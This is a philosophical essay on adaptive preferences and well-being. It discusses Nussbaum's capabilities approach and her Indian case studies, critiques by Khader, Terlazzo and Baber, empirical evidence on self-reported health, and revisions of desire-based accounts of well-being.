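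In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum writes that Jayamma never complained about the wages or the lack of promotion, and didn't see her husband's spending as wrong. These things were never going to change, and she spent no energy being upset about them. Nussbaum concludes that Jayamma seemed to have no sense that she was being wronged.

This fits poorly with other things Nussbaum reports. Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal", but sees no way of changing it. She refuses to work as a domestic servant, partly because her community considers it degrading and partly because, as she puts it, a servant is allied with "a class that is your enemy". She also had good reasons to stay at the kiln, which offered steadier work than farming or construction and let her bring her children. Perhaps she thought she had a bad deal but not that anyone had wronged her. But she doesn't sound satisfied,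 and the philosopher H. E. Baber has argued that women in such examples have not adapted at all.

Vasanti, a woman in her early thirties in Ahmedabad, wasn't satisfied either. Her husband gambled, drank and beat her, and he had a vasectomy for the cash the local government offered. She stayed for years. Nussbaum writes that Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad, but seems to have thought of it as something women have to put up with. She lacked the idea that she had rights and that her husband was violating them. She eventually left, borrowed from her brothers to buy a sewing machine, and repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union with its own bank. She now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

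The clearest case of contentment comes from women Nussbaum spoke to in a desert area near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh. They had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way to live, and they hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished. Then a government programme set out to change how they saw their situation. They now keep flies off their food, wash more often and press the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. They are also far less content than before. So if well-being were a feeling of satisfaction, the programme might have harmed them. Nussbaum thinks it plainly did them good, and the women don't want to go back.

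### The argument against subjective welfarism

These cases support an argument that Nussbaum published as a book chapter in 2000 and, under the same title, as an article in 2001. She argues against subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally for political purposes and that social choice should rest on adding them up in some way. She thinks this view is right to start from respect for persons but wrong to equate that with respect for their preferences.

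Satisfaction can differ from well-being because habit, fear, low expectations and injustice all affect what people want. If Jayamma has accepted the wage structure, a subjective welfarist has no basis for objecting to it. By the same reasoning, the women near Mahabubnagar don't need clean water if they aren't asking for it. Subjective welfarism therefore rules out fundamental criticism of unjust institutions, and Nussbaum thinks this is most serious when a country is choosing its basic political principles. Tradition and intimidation can weaken even people's preference for liberty. A government that never questions what people want may serve democracy badly, even if it looks democratic.

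A welfarist will reply that we should count only informed preferences. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, counted what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. He left out antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or sadism. Nussbaum argues that his proposal and those of Richard Brandt and Gary Becker show how hard it is to say anything sensible within a welfarist framework.

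Nussbaum argues that a procedure for correcting preferences either leaves too much uncorrected or relies on a view about what is good. Jayamma already knew what the men earned and that nobody would promote her, and more facts of that sort wouldn't have made her feel she was owed better. Requiring that she think of herself as the equal of any man and be free from intimidation would probably change what she wants, but only because we had put equality and freedom into the procedure. Nussbaum makes the same point about a proposal she thinks much stronger, Jean Hampton's test of whether both parties to a relationship could reasonably accept its burdens and benefits in an informed, unforced agreement based only on self-interest. Deciding what counts as reasonable, or as force, takes some moral judgement. Nussbaum concludes that any acceptable procedure will depend on so many values that we may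 as well begin with an account of what is good.

This doesn't prove that informed desires can never be an adequate measure of well-being. In Andhra Pradesh, learning about hygiene and seeing the results may have been enough to change what the women wanted, without any premise about equality. Nussbaum herself expects informed desires to match her list in many respects. The difficult cases are those where fear or power prevents that match, and the dispute is then over whether to trust the list or the desire.

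Nussbaum also rejects the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good. She calls this view "platonism" and finds it too disdainful of people's experience. She thinks desire helps us find out what belongs on a list of central goods, and gives the list some limited support once we have it. That the women near Mahabubnagar wouldn't return to their old lives is evidence of this second kind. It is weak evidence on its own, because the industrial workers in Elster's example wouldn't go back either, and they were less satisfied than their grandparents.

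### Ten capabilities

Nussbaum, unlike Sen, drew up a list of central capabilities, which she has revised several times. The usual version has ten entries, each shortened here.

| Capability | What a person must be able to do or have |
|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Be healthy, well fed and decently housed |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, make sexual and reproductive choices |
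| Senses, imagination and thought | Use her mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and be angry, without fear stunting her emotional life |
| Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it |
| Affiliation | Live with others, with self-respect and without discrimination |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
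| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property, seek work on equal terms |

For each capability there is a threshold, a level below which Nussbaum holds that a truly human life is not available. If we write c for a person's level of a capability and t for its threshold, she falls below the minimum when

cᵢ < tᵢ for at least one capability i.

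Nussbaum's standard doesn't count how satisfied a person feels, so a contented person can be badly off by it, just as she can be short-sighted without minding. A high level of one capability can't make up for a shortfall in another, because Nussbaum regards all ten as equally fundamental. Jayamma fell short at least on work, since her employers barred women from the better jobs. Neither she nor Vasanti had much education.

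Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are abilities a person has developed, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances in which she can use them. Unlocking the door would leave the servant free to go, but she may still lack the combined capability to live elsewhere if she has never handled money or learned to read.

The thresholds show only that a person is badly off. The promotion rule harmed Jayamma if she would have done better without it. She might have moved to a job paying up to ten rupees a day and been spared some of the decades she spent carrying bricks on her head. The rule could have harmed her in this way even if she never wanted the job.

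### A theory of justice or a theory of the good life?

Nussbaum uses her list mainly to supply principles that citizens can demand of their governments, although it looks like an objective-list account of well-being. She describes the result as a partial theory of justice. She wants people who disagree about religion and the good life to be able to accept the list, so it can't depend on any single view of what makes a life go best. For the same reason, she makes capability the political goal and leaves people to decide what to do with their opportunities.

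A theory of justice and a theory of well-being can therefore have different implications for the same person. A monk who has given up property, sex and most kinds of play has no complaint against the state as long as he could have had them. An objective-list theorist who thinks those things are good for people must say the monk's life lacks something, though the monk may have gained more than he lost. A person might also be above every threshold and still be miserable. If we know only that Jayamma's society treated her unjustly, we don't know how well her life went.

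Nussbaum does not entirely separate the question of what people are owed from the question of how well their lives are going. She also uses capabilities to compare the quality of life in different countries, and she argues that whatever makes preferences a bad basis for political principles makes them a bad measure of how people are doing. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) points out that Nussbaum began with an openly perfectionist theory, on which there is an objective human good that people ought to pursue. In the early 1990s she presented the capabilities as part of what makes a life human at all. That version implies that the contented servant's life is going badly, while the later, political version implies only that she has not been given what she is owed, unless we add a premise about what is good for her.

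### Khader's definition and Terlazzo's proposal

Nussbaum never said exactly what makes a preference adaptive, but she did say that adjusting to circumstances isn't always bad. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird has spared himself a lifetime of frustration. Terlazzo reports that Nussbaum thought we need an account of justice and of central goods to distinguish this child's case from Jayamma's. But Nussbaum relied on examples and didn't explain whether every failure to want something on her list of central goods counts as adaptive.

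In a definition quoted by LibreTexts, the philosopher Serene Khader wrote in 2011 that an adaptive preference is one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed under conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that we don't think she would have formed under favourable ones. In Khader's more practical wording of the last condition, the person might change her preference if she encountered better conditions and had a chance to examine it. A preference can fit one wording but not the other. For example, a servant who is now eighty might never have wanted this life if she had grown up free, yet nothing may change her mind now.

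Khader's definition is narrower than the minimal one used so far. The walker who comes to love the valleys has an adaptive preference in the minimal sense but not in Khader's, because her love of valleys doesn't hinder her flourishing. The servant's preference fits Khader's definition if her life in the household falls short of basic flourishing. The definition doesn't depend on whether the preference is her own, so applying it to her doesn't imply that she can't think for herself. But harm is part of the definition, so calling her preference adaptive can't be our evidence that she is badly off. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has replied to Khader that adaptation itself is then irrelevant.

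Khader's interest is practical, since she writes for people who work to reduce deprivation. In *Adaptive preferences* (2015), Terlazzo separates political accounts like Khader's from accounts that philosophers develop for a theory of well-being. She thinks the political accounts are less developed and so more open to criticism, and she strengthens them with elements of the well-being accounts. She then uses the aim of reducing oppression to show where the well-being accounts fall short.

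Each side might need the other. An aid worker who wants to change the servant's preference should be able to say how the change would benefit her, which is a question about well-being. A philosopher might answer it by describing what the servant would want after a lifetime of freedom. But the aid worker can't find that out, and telling the servant that her present wants don't count could add to the insults she already puts up with.

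### Goods that leave a person cold

An objective standard is open to Railton's objection that a thing can hardly be good for someone if it means nothing to her. If the servant goes to school, learns to read novels and finds them as dull as she had expected, an objective-list theorist who counts literature as a good must still say that her life has improved in one respect. She could reasonably doubt that this is an improvement for her.

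One reply is that Vasanti's indifference to schooling proves little, since deprivation may have caused it. Nussbaum observes that Vasanti, who is illiterate, didn't seem to want an education, and finds this unsurprising because Vasanti couldn't see how it would improve her life. Many other members of her union quickly learned to read once they saw women working as bank tellers and organisers. Railton's own version of the worry allows for such indifference, because it requires only that a person's good would attract her if she were rational and aware.

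The reply works for people who would come to enjoy the good if they had a proper chance at it, but not for the servant who has had the chance and is still bored. A defender of Nussbaum's political theory can answer that justice required only the opportunity, which the servant was free to turn down. An objective-list theorist about well-being can't give this answer, and must either insist that reading benefits the servant anyway or adopt the hybrid view and concede that it doesn't.

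The women near Mahabubnagar didn't think of themselves as malnourished, but food and clean water would have given them strength for whatever else they wanted to do, so it seems easy to say that these things were good for them. It is harder to say this of literature, play and concern for other species, because a person who takes no interest in them may get nothing else out of them. The alienation objection is therefore weakest against the parts of the list that deal with severe poverty, which are also the parts that Sen and Nussbaum used to make their case.

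### Paternalism

The other common charge is that this approach treats oppressed women as dupes and gives outsiders permission to manage their lives. Nussbaum acknowledges that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already have their own ideas about what is right. She replies that Marxists with a theory of false consciousness are not the only ones who distrust preferences formed by ignorance and injustice. Mill had similar ideas about the sexes, and Rawls about how unjust conditions affect what people want. Her more direct answer is that the list protects choice, since a government that makes it possible for Jayamma to train as a brick moulder does not force her to become one.

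Terlazzo thinks this answers only half of the charge. She distinguishes two kinds of respect we owe to people as moral agents. Primary recognition respect requires us to let them live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum's focus on opportunities secures it. Secondary recognition respect requires us to recognise the value of their convictions even where these conflict with our list. If we classify a woman's deepest preferences as defective, we fail to show her this second kind of respect, even if we never interfere with her. The complaint seems stronger against calling preferences defective than against protecting opportunities. A woman who wants no property of her own loses nothing when the law allows her to own some, but she may well object to being told that her indifference is defective.

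Robeyns points out in LibreTexts that focusing on opportunities also has a drawback. If a person has a real opportunity and doesn't use it, a capability theorist will normally attribute this to her free choice. But she may have turned it down because she has adapted, or because she wrongly believes it isn't open to her. Letting people draw up the list themselves doesn't avoid the problem, because a group that has learned to expect little may leave out the things it has been denied.

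Khader responds by working the question out with the people concerned. An aid worker who suspects that some women have adaptive preferences first talks to them to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If she still has good reason for her suspicion, she discusses it with them, and together they look for a strategy for change. Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township relied on similar discussions. Khader keeps her idea of flourishing basic and rather vague so that people from different cultures are more likely to agree on it.

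One purpose of these discussions is to protect against the aid worker's own mistakes, of which Khader describes three. She may attribute a choice to psychology when the cause is a lack of options, as when a woman doesn't send her daughter to school because there is no school. She may overlook a trade-off. An observer who saw Jayamma accept poor wages without protest might miss that the kiln gave her regular work and a place to bring her children. Or she may fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar form.

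Outsiders are especially likely to mistake devotion for low expectations where people hold something sacred. A woman who fasts or enters an enclosed convent gives up things on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, but she may not think of food or travel as goods she has traded for some other benefit. Treating her vow as a symptom of low expectations would misunderstand it, and offering her compensation might offend her. Yet some customs that communities call sacred keep women hungry or confined. Nussbaum argues that the law must balance the importance of religion in people's search for meaning, including women's, against the damage it can do to other parts of their lives. A woman who fasts out of devotion and one who has learned not to expect enough food may look much the same from outside, and both may say they are content.

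## Do people really adapt their desires to hardship?

Suppose that twenty years ago an interviewer asked the servant to score her life out of ten, and she gave it a 3. Today she gives it an 8, although nothing in the household has changed. She may have stopped wanting the things she lacked. She may want them as much as ever but feel more cheerful from day to day. She may feel exactly as she did but score her life higher because she now compares herself with the other servants rather than with the family. Or she may still want to leave but see no point in saying so. People call all four adaptation, but only the first is a change in what she wants, so only the first is a difficulty for a desire account.

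| What may have changed | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| What she wants | She turns down a better life that she understands and believes she can have, though she would once have taken it |
| How she feels | Her mood improves, but she would still give up a lot to change her situation |
| How she uses the scale | She gives a higher score than before to the same description of somebody else's life |
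| Whether she bothers to ask | She takes the better life once she believes it is really on offer |

Even a refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because she might be afraid of the household. But a researcher with only her two scores can't tell the four apart at all.

### Widows and widowers in Bengal

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum reports in *Women and Human Development* that 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", against 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective of the two words. Yet Indian widows tend to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen attributed the widows' answers to their "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate".

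The gap is enormous, but it is in what people said about their health. A widow might have said she was well because she had low standards for a woman in her position, didn't recognise her symptoms, or didn't like complaining to a stranger. In each case, she could still have wanted to be healthy. The men may also account for part of the gap. Nussbaum remarks that people used to being looked after may be unusually discontented once the person who looked after them has gone.

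Sen (2002), in *Health*, made a similar comparison between Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where schools and clinics were poor and lives were short, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation was that people with more education and better medical care are better at recognising what is wrong with them.

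In India, uneducated people report more illness than their educated neighbours, though one might expect the reverse if people adapted their desires to hardship. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) analysed a national survey from the first half of 2014 and found that people with post-secondary education were about 41 per cent less likely to report a recent ailment than people with no formal schooling. Subramanian and others had found a similar pattern in surveys from 1995 to 2004. But people in the top fifth by household spending were about 2 percentage points more likely to report an ailment than those in the bottom fifth. The contrast between states also remained after adjusting for education, spending and other characteristics, with the odds of reporting an ailment in Bihar about a third of those in Kerala. Srinivasan and colleagues call their results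 tentative.

These results count against any simple rule that people complain less the worse off they are. But uneducated people may have been a good deal sicker than they said, which only an examination could show. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, used a 2010 survey of 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure or chronic lung disease. Survey staff then took three blood pressure readings and tested how fast people could breathe out. The self-reports missed so much disease that, by Onur and Velamuri's estimate, a researcher who relied on them would understate the effect of either condition by more than 80 per cent. A similar study of blood pressure in England had put the figure at 68 per cent, so the problem isn't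 confined to poor countries, though it seems to be worse in India.

High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and people who never see a doctor can't report a diagnosis. These people didn't know they were ill, which is different from all four kinds of adaptation in the table. A man who doesn't know his blood pressure is high hasn't lowered his standards or stopped wanting to be well. Much of what looks like acceptance in health surveys may be ignorance of this kind.

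Researchers can also test directly whether people use a rating scale differently. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of illness and disability in a survey from 1995–96. They found that the region where a woman lived generally made a significant difference to how she perceived her health. Hirve (2014), in *‘In general, how do you feel today?’*, corrects for such differences with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose health everyone rates along with their own. If one woman says a man who gets breathless on the stairs is in good health, and another says he is in poor health, they probably have different standards, and we can adjust their ratings of themselves to match. The method assumes that both women picture the same man and judge him by the standards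 they apply to themselves.

This evidence is good reason to distrust self-reports as a measure of how well deprived people are doing, which was Sen's main point. But hardly any of it is about what those people want.

### Cheerful patients who would rather be well

Some medical research measures mood and preference in the same people. Patients with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect theirs would be with those conditions. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, compare these findings with what such patients would give up to be well. They had asked people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, to imagine that they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would trade for normal bowel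 function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent of that time.

These patients' feelings had largely adapted, but their preferences had not. They resemble the woman in Sen's argument who becomes easier to please in confinement but still ranks freedom above it. A hedonist who looked only at their moods would find little harm in the colostomy, while a desire theorist would find a lot, because the patients badly want something they don't have.

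The patients' answers varied around the median, and the trade was hypothetical. Loewenstein and Ubel themselves stress how badly people predict their own happiness, so the patients may also have overestimated how much better they would feel. Emotional adaptation is also neither universal nor complete. The comparison with the servant is weaker still, because most people with a colostomy remember life without one. Still, the patients show that a person can be in good spirits without having changed what she wants, so we can't infer a change of desire from contentment alone.

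### What choices can and can't show

Economists usually prefer to observe what people choose. A choice shows how someone ranks the options she has but, as a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* points out, not how she would rank options she doesn't have. If a woman carries bricks when the alternative is hunger, we can infer that she prefers carrying bricks to hunger, but not that she prefers it to making bricks.

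Even in a laboratory, people's choices can make it look as if their preferences changed when they didn't. In the common free-choice method, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated alike, and then rate everything again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down, and psychologists took this as a sign that choosing had changed what people wanted. But imprecise ratings can produce the same result. Suppose you really value one poster at 6 and another at 4, but carelessly rate both at 5. You will probably choose the first poster, and if you rate more carefully the second time, you will give them a 6 and a 4. Your ratings are now 2 points apart, although your preferences haven't changed. To detect a real change, an experimenter needs a second group who rate the items twice before they choose. If the gap between the chosen and rejected items grows as much in that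 group, choosing didn't cause it.

An experiment on sour grapes would face a similar problem if it only compared people who had failed to get a prize with people who had succeeded, since those who failed may have cared less to begin with. The experimenter would have to decide at random who fails, ask everyone how much they would value the prize, and then give everyone a chance to get it. If the people who had failed rated the prize lower but still tried to get it, it would be doubtful whether they had ever stopped wanting it.

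### Baber's challenge

H. E. Baber has argued since 2007 that most people whom philosophers describe as having adapted are really making the best of bad options while still preferring better ones. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber traces the mistake to a confusion between desire and preference. She thinks Nussbaum and other critics treat a desire as something like a craving, which makes a person angry or frustrated when it goes unmet. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. Someone who has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer studying it to studying Spanish, in the sense that she would choose it if she knew about it.

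A person can stop craving something and still prefer it. Baber gives her own diet as an example. She no longer yearns for bread and cheese, and at the supermarket she walks straight to the vegetables. But she would gorge on cheese if she could do it without gaining weight, so her preferences haven't changed. She reads Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes the same way. The fox would jump for the grapes if they came within reach, so he preferred them all along and was deceiving himself when he said otherwise.

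She then applies this to Jayamma, whose preferences she ranks as follows, from best to worst:

1. a better job, and no frustration
2. the present job, and no frustration
3. the present job, and constant frustration

The first option is out of reach. Jayamma knows this from seeing how life goes for other women in her position, and she sensibly settles for the second option rather than the third. Her calm shows only that she prefers the second to the third, not whether she prefers the first to the second. Nussbaum took Jayamma's refusal to waste energy on things that couldn't be changed as a sign of adaptation, but Baber thinks any rational person would think the same way.

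If this is right, a desire theorist who counts preferences of this kind can easily explain why Jayamma is badly off. Her life is low on her own ranking, and she would be better off with the job she prefers. The theorist also doesn't have to recommend leaving her where she is, because the remedy is to give her better options.

Baber extends the argument to what people say they approve of. In one global survey, 96 per cent of women in Rwanda said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife. She suspects that many of the women in such surveys were reporting the local rules, as someone might report a speed limit, and had never had reason to ask whether the rules were right. In Nigeria the proportion of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Education and household wealth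 were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it, and Baber thinks this is because they expose women to how other people live. But the fall is equally compatible with a real change in values, since some women may have been giving their own opinion, as the survey asked.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change under pressure. Her example is the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, in which hostages grew attached to their captors, rejected official help and kept defending the robbers after being freed. One of them later said that her values and morals had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare. She also argued in 2007 that people who really have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off having that taste satisfied, and that they are badly off because they cannot get anything better.

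### What the women did when their options changed

Vasanti's case supports Baber's view. By Nussbaum's own account, Vasanti believed all along that her marriage was bad and wanted the violence to end. Baber thinks that Vasanti preferred a home with beatings to destitution without them, and that she wrongly assumed those were her only choices. She left her husband when her family unexpectedly took her back. She later learned that she had a right not to be beaten, which changed her view of what he had done but not her wish that he would stop.

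Nobody ran the same test on Jayamma. Baber says she would jump at a better job. That is plausible, since the men's jobs were lighter and better paid, but Nussbaum writes that Jayamma didn't think the division of labour at the kiln was bad. No employer offered her one of those jobs, and neither philosopher reports whether she would have taken one. We know even less about her domestic life. Jayamma didn't think it wrong that her husband spent his wages on himself, and she might have kept that view if he had offered her half.

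The women near Mahabubnagar are harder to classify. When Nussbaum asked what the government programme had changed most, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now. Baber thinks they wanted clean water and electricity all along and only learned that they could get them. She points out that they would hardly have said beforehand that they enjoyed being malnourished. That is surely true, but they might not have said that they wanted a health visitor either. They hadn't thought of their conditions as unhealthy, so the programme taught them both that something was wrong and that something could be done about it. Baber can still say that they preferred clean water before the programme, because she defines a person's preferences as whatever that person would choose with full information. In a more ordinary sense of "want", they may have begun to want it only when they learned what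 dirty water was doing to them.

Another problem is that people's later choices don't prove what they wanted before. A woman who accepts a better job may have wanted it for years, or she may have adapted to the lack of it and now be adapting back. Elster expected adaptive preferences to reverse when options change, as they do in the farm labourer who has merely got used to the city. So he and Baber both predict that people will take the better option once it is available. To decide between them, we would have to ask people, while that option was still closed to them, what they would choose if it were open, as was done with the colostomy patients, and make sure that they understood the option.

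The evidence supports Sen's claim that satisfaction and self-reports are poor measures of deprived people's well-being. It also shows that people's feelings can recover considerably after misfortune while their preferences stay the same. It gives much less support to the claim that hardship commonly changes what people would choose if they could choose freely, and Nussbaum's cases don't establish that claim. Baber's alternative explains Vasanti's case well and Jayamma's plausibly, but it is partly a conjecture about what people would have done. It also doesn't cover the servant if she would still rather stay even when she knew exactly what a free life would be like and could have one tomorrow.

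## Can an account of well-being based on desire explain the harm?

A servant who would turn down a free life that she fully understood is a hard case for desire theorists. Preferences like hers also create a problem for governments and aid agencies. Baber reports Khader's view that anyone who makes preference satisfaction the aim of development is then obliged to fulfil preferences that bad circumstances have deformed. Philosophers who want to keep some version of the desire account have suggested several revisions, which are easier to compare using a simpler example than the servant's life.

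### Ana and the school

Suppose Ana has a desire of strength 10 for a degree and one of strength 4 for company. We can score her life as we scored the servant's, by subtracting the strength of her frustrated desires from that of her satisfied ones. She has company whatever happens, but she can get a degree only if the local school stays open.

| What happens | Degree | Company | Well-being | Harm from the closure |
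|---|---|---|---|---|
| The school stays open | +10 | +4 | 14 | – |
| It closes, and Ana wants what she wanted before | −10 | +4 | −6 | 20 |
| It closes, and she stops wanting a degree | 0 | +4 | 4 | 10 |
| It closes, she stops wanting a degree, and her desire for company grows to 14 | 0 | +14 | 14 | 0 |

We have to assume that Ana wants both things for their own sake, because most desire theorists ignore desires for mere means. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel her trip, and the snow that then falls does her no good. If Ana wanted the degree only to get a job, we would count the job instead.

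Suppose Ana becomes resigned, meaning that she simply stops wanting the degree. She now has everything she wants, but the closure has still harmed her by 10, because she would have scored 14 instead of 4 if the school had stayed open. As with the servant, a desire theorist can say that she is harmed although she is satisfied, and that losing the desire was good for her once the school had closed.

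Even this result depends on how we measure desires. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, thinks that we could in theory do such sums if we can compare the strengths of different desires. Here we also have to compare strengths between two lives that Ana might lead. Suppose we knew only how much each desire matters to her relative to her other desires in the same life. With the school open, the degree would make up 10/14 of what she cares about and company 4/14, and both desires would be satisfied. Once she was resigned, company would be all she cares about, and she would have it. She would score 100 per cent in both lives, so the comparison would show no harm. An economist who infers Ana's desires from the trade-offs she makes has roughly this limited information.

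Now suppose that Ana also comes to want company much more than she did, and call this version of her sociable Ana. Resigned Ana only thinks less of what she lost, as Elster expected of adaptation. Sociable Ana also thinks more of what she has left, which brings her score back to 14, so on the simple account the closure hasn't harmed her overall.

Ana has the same friends as before and sees them just as often. Their company used to add 4 points to her life and now adds 14, only because she wants it more. A desire theorist can say that the closure harmed her in one respect, because she lost the degree, and that a gain of 10 elsewhere made up for it. This is the hard case because that gain comes entirely from her wanting more strongly something she would have had anyway.

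Some of the difficulty may come from two senses of "want". Heathwood distinguishes finding a thing truly appealing from merely being disposed to try to get it, and suggests that a desire theorist could count only wants of the first kind. If Ana can't bear an evening alone but enjoys her friends' company no more than she used to, such a theorist can leave her desire for company at 4, and the harm is 10 again. If she has come to love their company, the 14 stands.

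Tomas, unlike Ana, never wanted a degree and has always wanted company at strength 14. He has plenty of it, and few people would think that the closure harmed him. Heathwood suggests that if someone has no interest at all in a good such as knowledge, it is at least as plausible that the good does nothing for him as that it benefits him. But sociable Ana now wants and has exactly the same things as Tomas. Anyone who thinks that the closure harmed her but not him has to point to a difference in their pasts, or in what each of them might have wanted instead. Someone who says that it harmed them both because learning is good for everyone has given up the desire account.

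### Giving Ana the facts

Ana might want a degree again if she were better informed, and an informed-desire account would count that desire. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, considered an early version, on which a person's good is what he would desire if he could accurately foresee, emotionally as well as intellectually, what getting it would be like. Later versions count what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts, those that can be stated without saying what is good or bad.

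Heathwood illustrates the appeal of an informed-desire account with an example in which he badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. On this account, the pie isn't good for him, because he wouldn't want it if he knew. Heathwood thinks the simple account doesn't need this change. Eating the pie is good in itself for him because he wants it, but it is bad for him overall because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires.

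Information could restore Ana's desire for a degree if she had lost it through ignorance. Suppose she stopped wanting a degree because her neighbours told her, wrongly, that people from her village always fail. On learning the truth, she might want it again at strength 10. If her desire for company stayed at 14, her score with the school closed would be 14 − 10 = 4, and the closure would have harmed her by 10.

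But Ana's values may have changed along with her beliefs. She may know what the lectures are like, what graduates earn and how it feels to understand a difficult proof, and still not care. In that case her informed desires are the ones she already has, and she still scores 14. Information might not restore a desire she has lost, just as it might not stop Rawls's mathematician from wanting to count blades of grass.

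A defender of the informed-desire account could suppose that full information would give Ana the same desires however her life had gone. If she would always want a degree at 10 and company at 4, the closure has left her 20 points worse off, just as it would have if she had never adapted. But we need a reason to expect those desires rather than Tomas's. If the reason is that anyone who really understood learning would see that it is worth having, then the value of learning, rather than Ana's desires, explains the harm.

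Parfit argues that, on a desire account, the facts that inform a person's desires can't include alleged facts about what is good for her. An objective-list theorist might claim that anyone who knew those facts would want what is on the list, so that the two accounts always agree about what is good for a person. They would still disagree about why it is good. On the desire account, it is bad for you to be deceived because you don't want to be, whereas on the objective-list account you don't want to be deceived because it is bad for you. Parfit points out that Sidgwick moved to the objective-list side when he ended by identifying a person's good with what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason.

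Another problem arises even if information would change what Ana wants. James Griffin remarked that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, although he might love it if he had trained his palate. Likewise, a place at the school might do sociable Ana no good, even if a better-informed Ana would be delighted with it. The common response, which Railton and others developed, is to ask what the informed Ana would want for Ana as she is.

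This makes the informed Ana an adviser who may not wish the actual Ana well. Heathwood imagines an adviser who finds his ignorant self so pathetic that he wishes that self ill. We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Ana, but the account would then be circular, because it would define what is good for Ana as what someone who wants what is good for her would want for her. An adviser who knows only ordinary facts speaks from something like Ana's own standpoint, but she may well tell Ana to enjoy her friends.

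### Parfit's addict and life as a whole

Sociable Ana's extra points look a little like those of Parfit's addict, who is promised a lifelong supply of a drug. Parfit designs the case so that pleasure and pain play almost no part in it. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire for the drug becomes painful only if an hour passes without a dose. The addict spends the rest of each day as before.

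You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret having become one. But that desire may be much weaker than the desire for the drug you wake up with each morning. Suppose, using invented figures, that your frustrated wish not to be an addict counts for −50 over a year, and each morning's satisfied desire counts for 8. After a year, the drug has added 365 × 8 = 2,920 points and subtracted 50, so by this count you are 2,870 points better off. Parfit finds it implausible that you are better off at all.

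Desire theorists could ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in pain and would prefer not to have that desire, so ignoring it would imply that the pain isn't bad for her. Some philosophers instead count only the desires that a person wants to have, but Heathwood objects that this leaves out animals and people who never reflect on their desires. Neither restriction would exclude sociable Ana's desire for company, because she is glad to have it.

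Parfit prefers the global version of the desire account, which is based on preferences about a life, or part of one, as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and you took the morning cravings into account when you formed that preference, so the account doesn't need to count them again. He supports this version with a choice between fifty wonderful years and an endless life that is always barely worth living. If we add up satisfied desires, the endless life is eventually better, since each day adds a little to the total. Parfit expects he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

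His addict, too, would prefer to be free of the drug whatever happened, but Ana, like the servant, would prefer whichever life she was leading.

Parfit discusses a smaller choice with the same structure. He can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and whichever he does, he will never regret it. If we counted only the preferences he has after choosing, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concludes that we must also count the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading it is better for him.

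We can do the same for Ana. If she would be much gladder of her life as a student than she is of her present life among her friends, the closure harmed her, even though she doesn't regret it. If she would be equally glad of either, her preferences give us no reason to call one life better. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier or her present preferences should take priority, and the global version doesn't settle that by itself.

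The global version brings in no objective standard, but it depends on people having desires about their lives as a whole. Heathwood asks what it implies for those who have none. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* raises the related difficulty that whole possible worlds may be too complex for a person even to conceive of. We can hardly expect the servant to have a settled preference between her own life and one she has never seen. We could ask what she would prefer if she could picture both, but then we would be idealising her desires again.

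### Wanting what is likely

In 2010, Dale Dorsey attributed the problem to a bias towards the status quo. People tend to come to prefer what they are likely to get over what they are unlikely to get, so a theory that measures well-being by preferences has the same bias. Dorsey objected that what is better for someone cannot depend on what is likelier to happen, a principle he called Independence. If a degree would be better for Ana than more time with her friends, it should stay better whether her chance of getting one is 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

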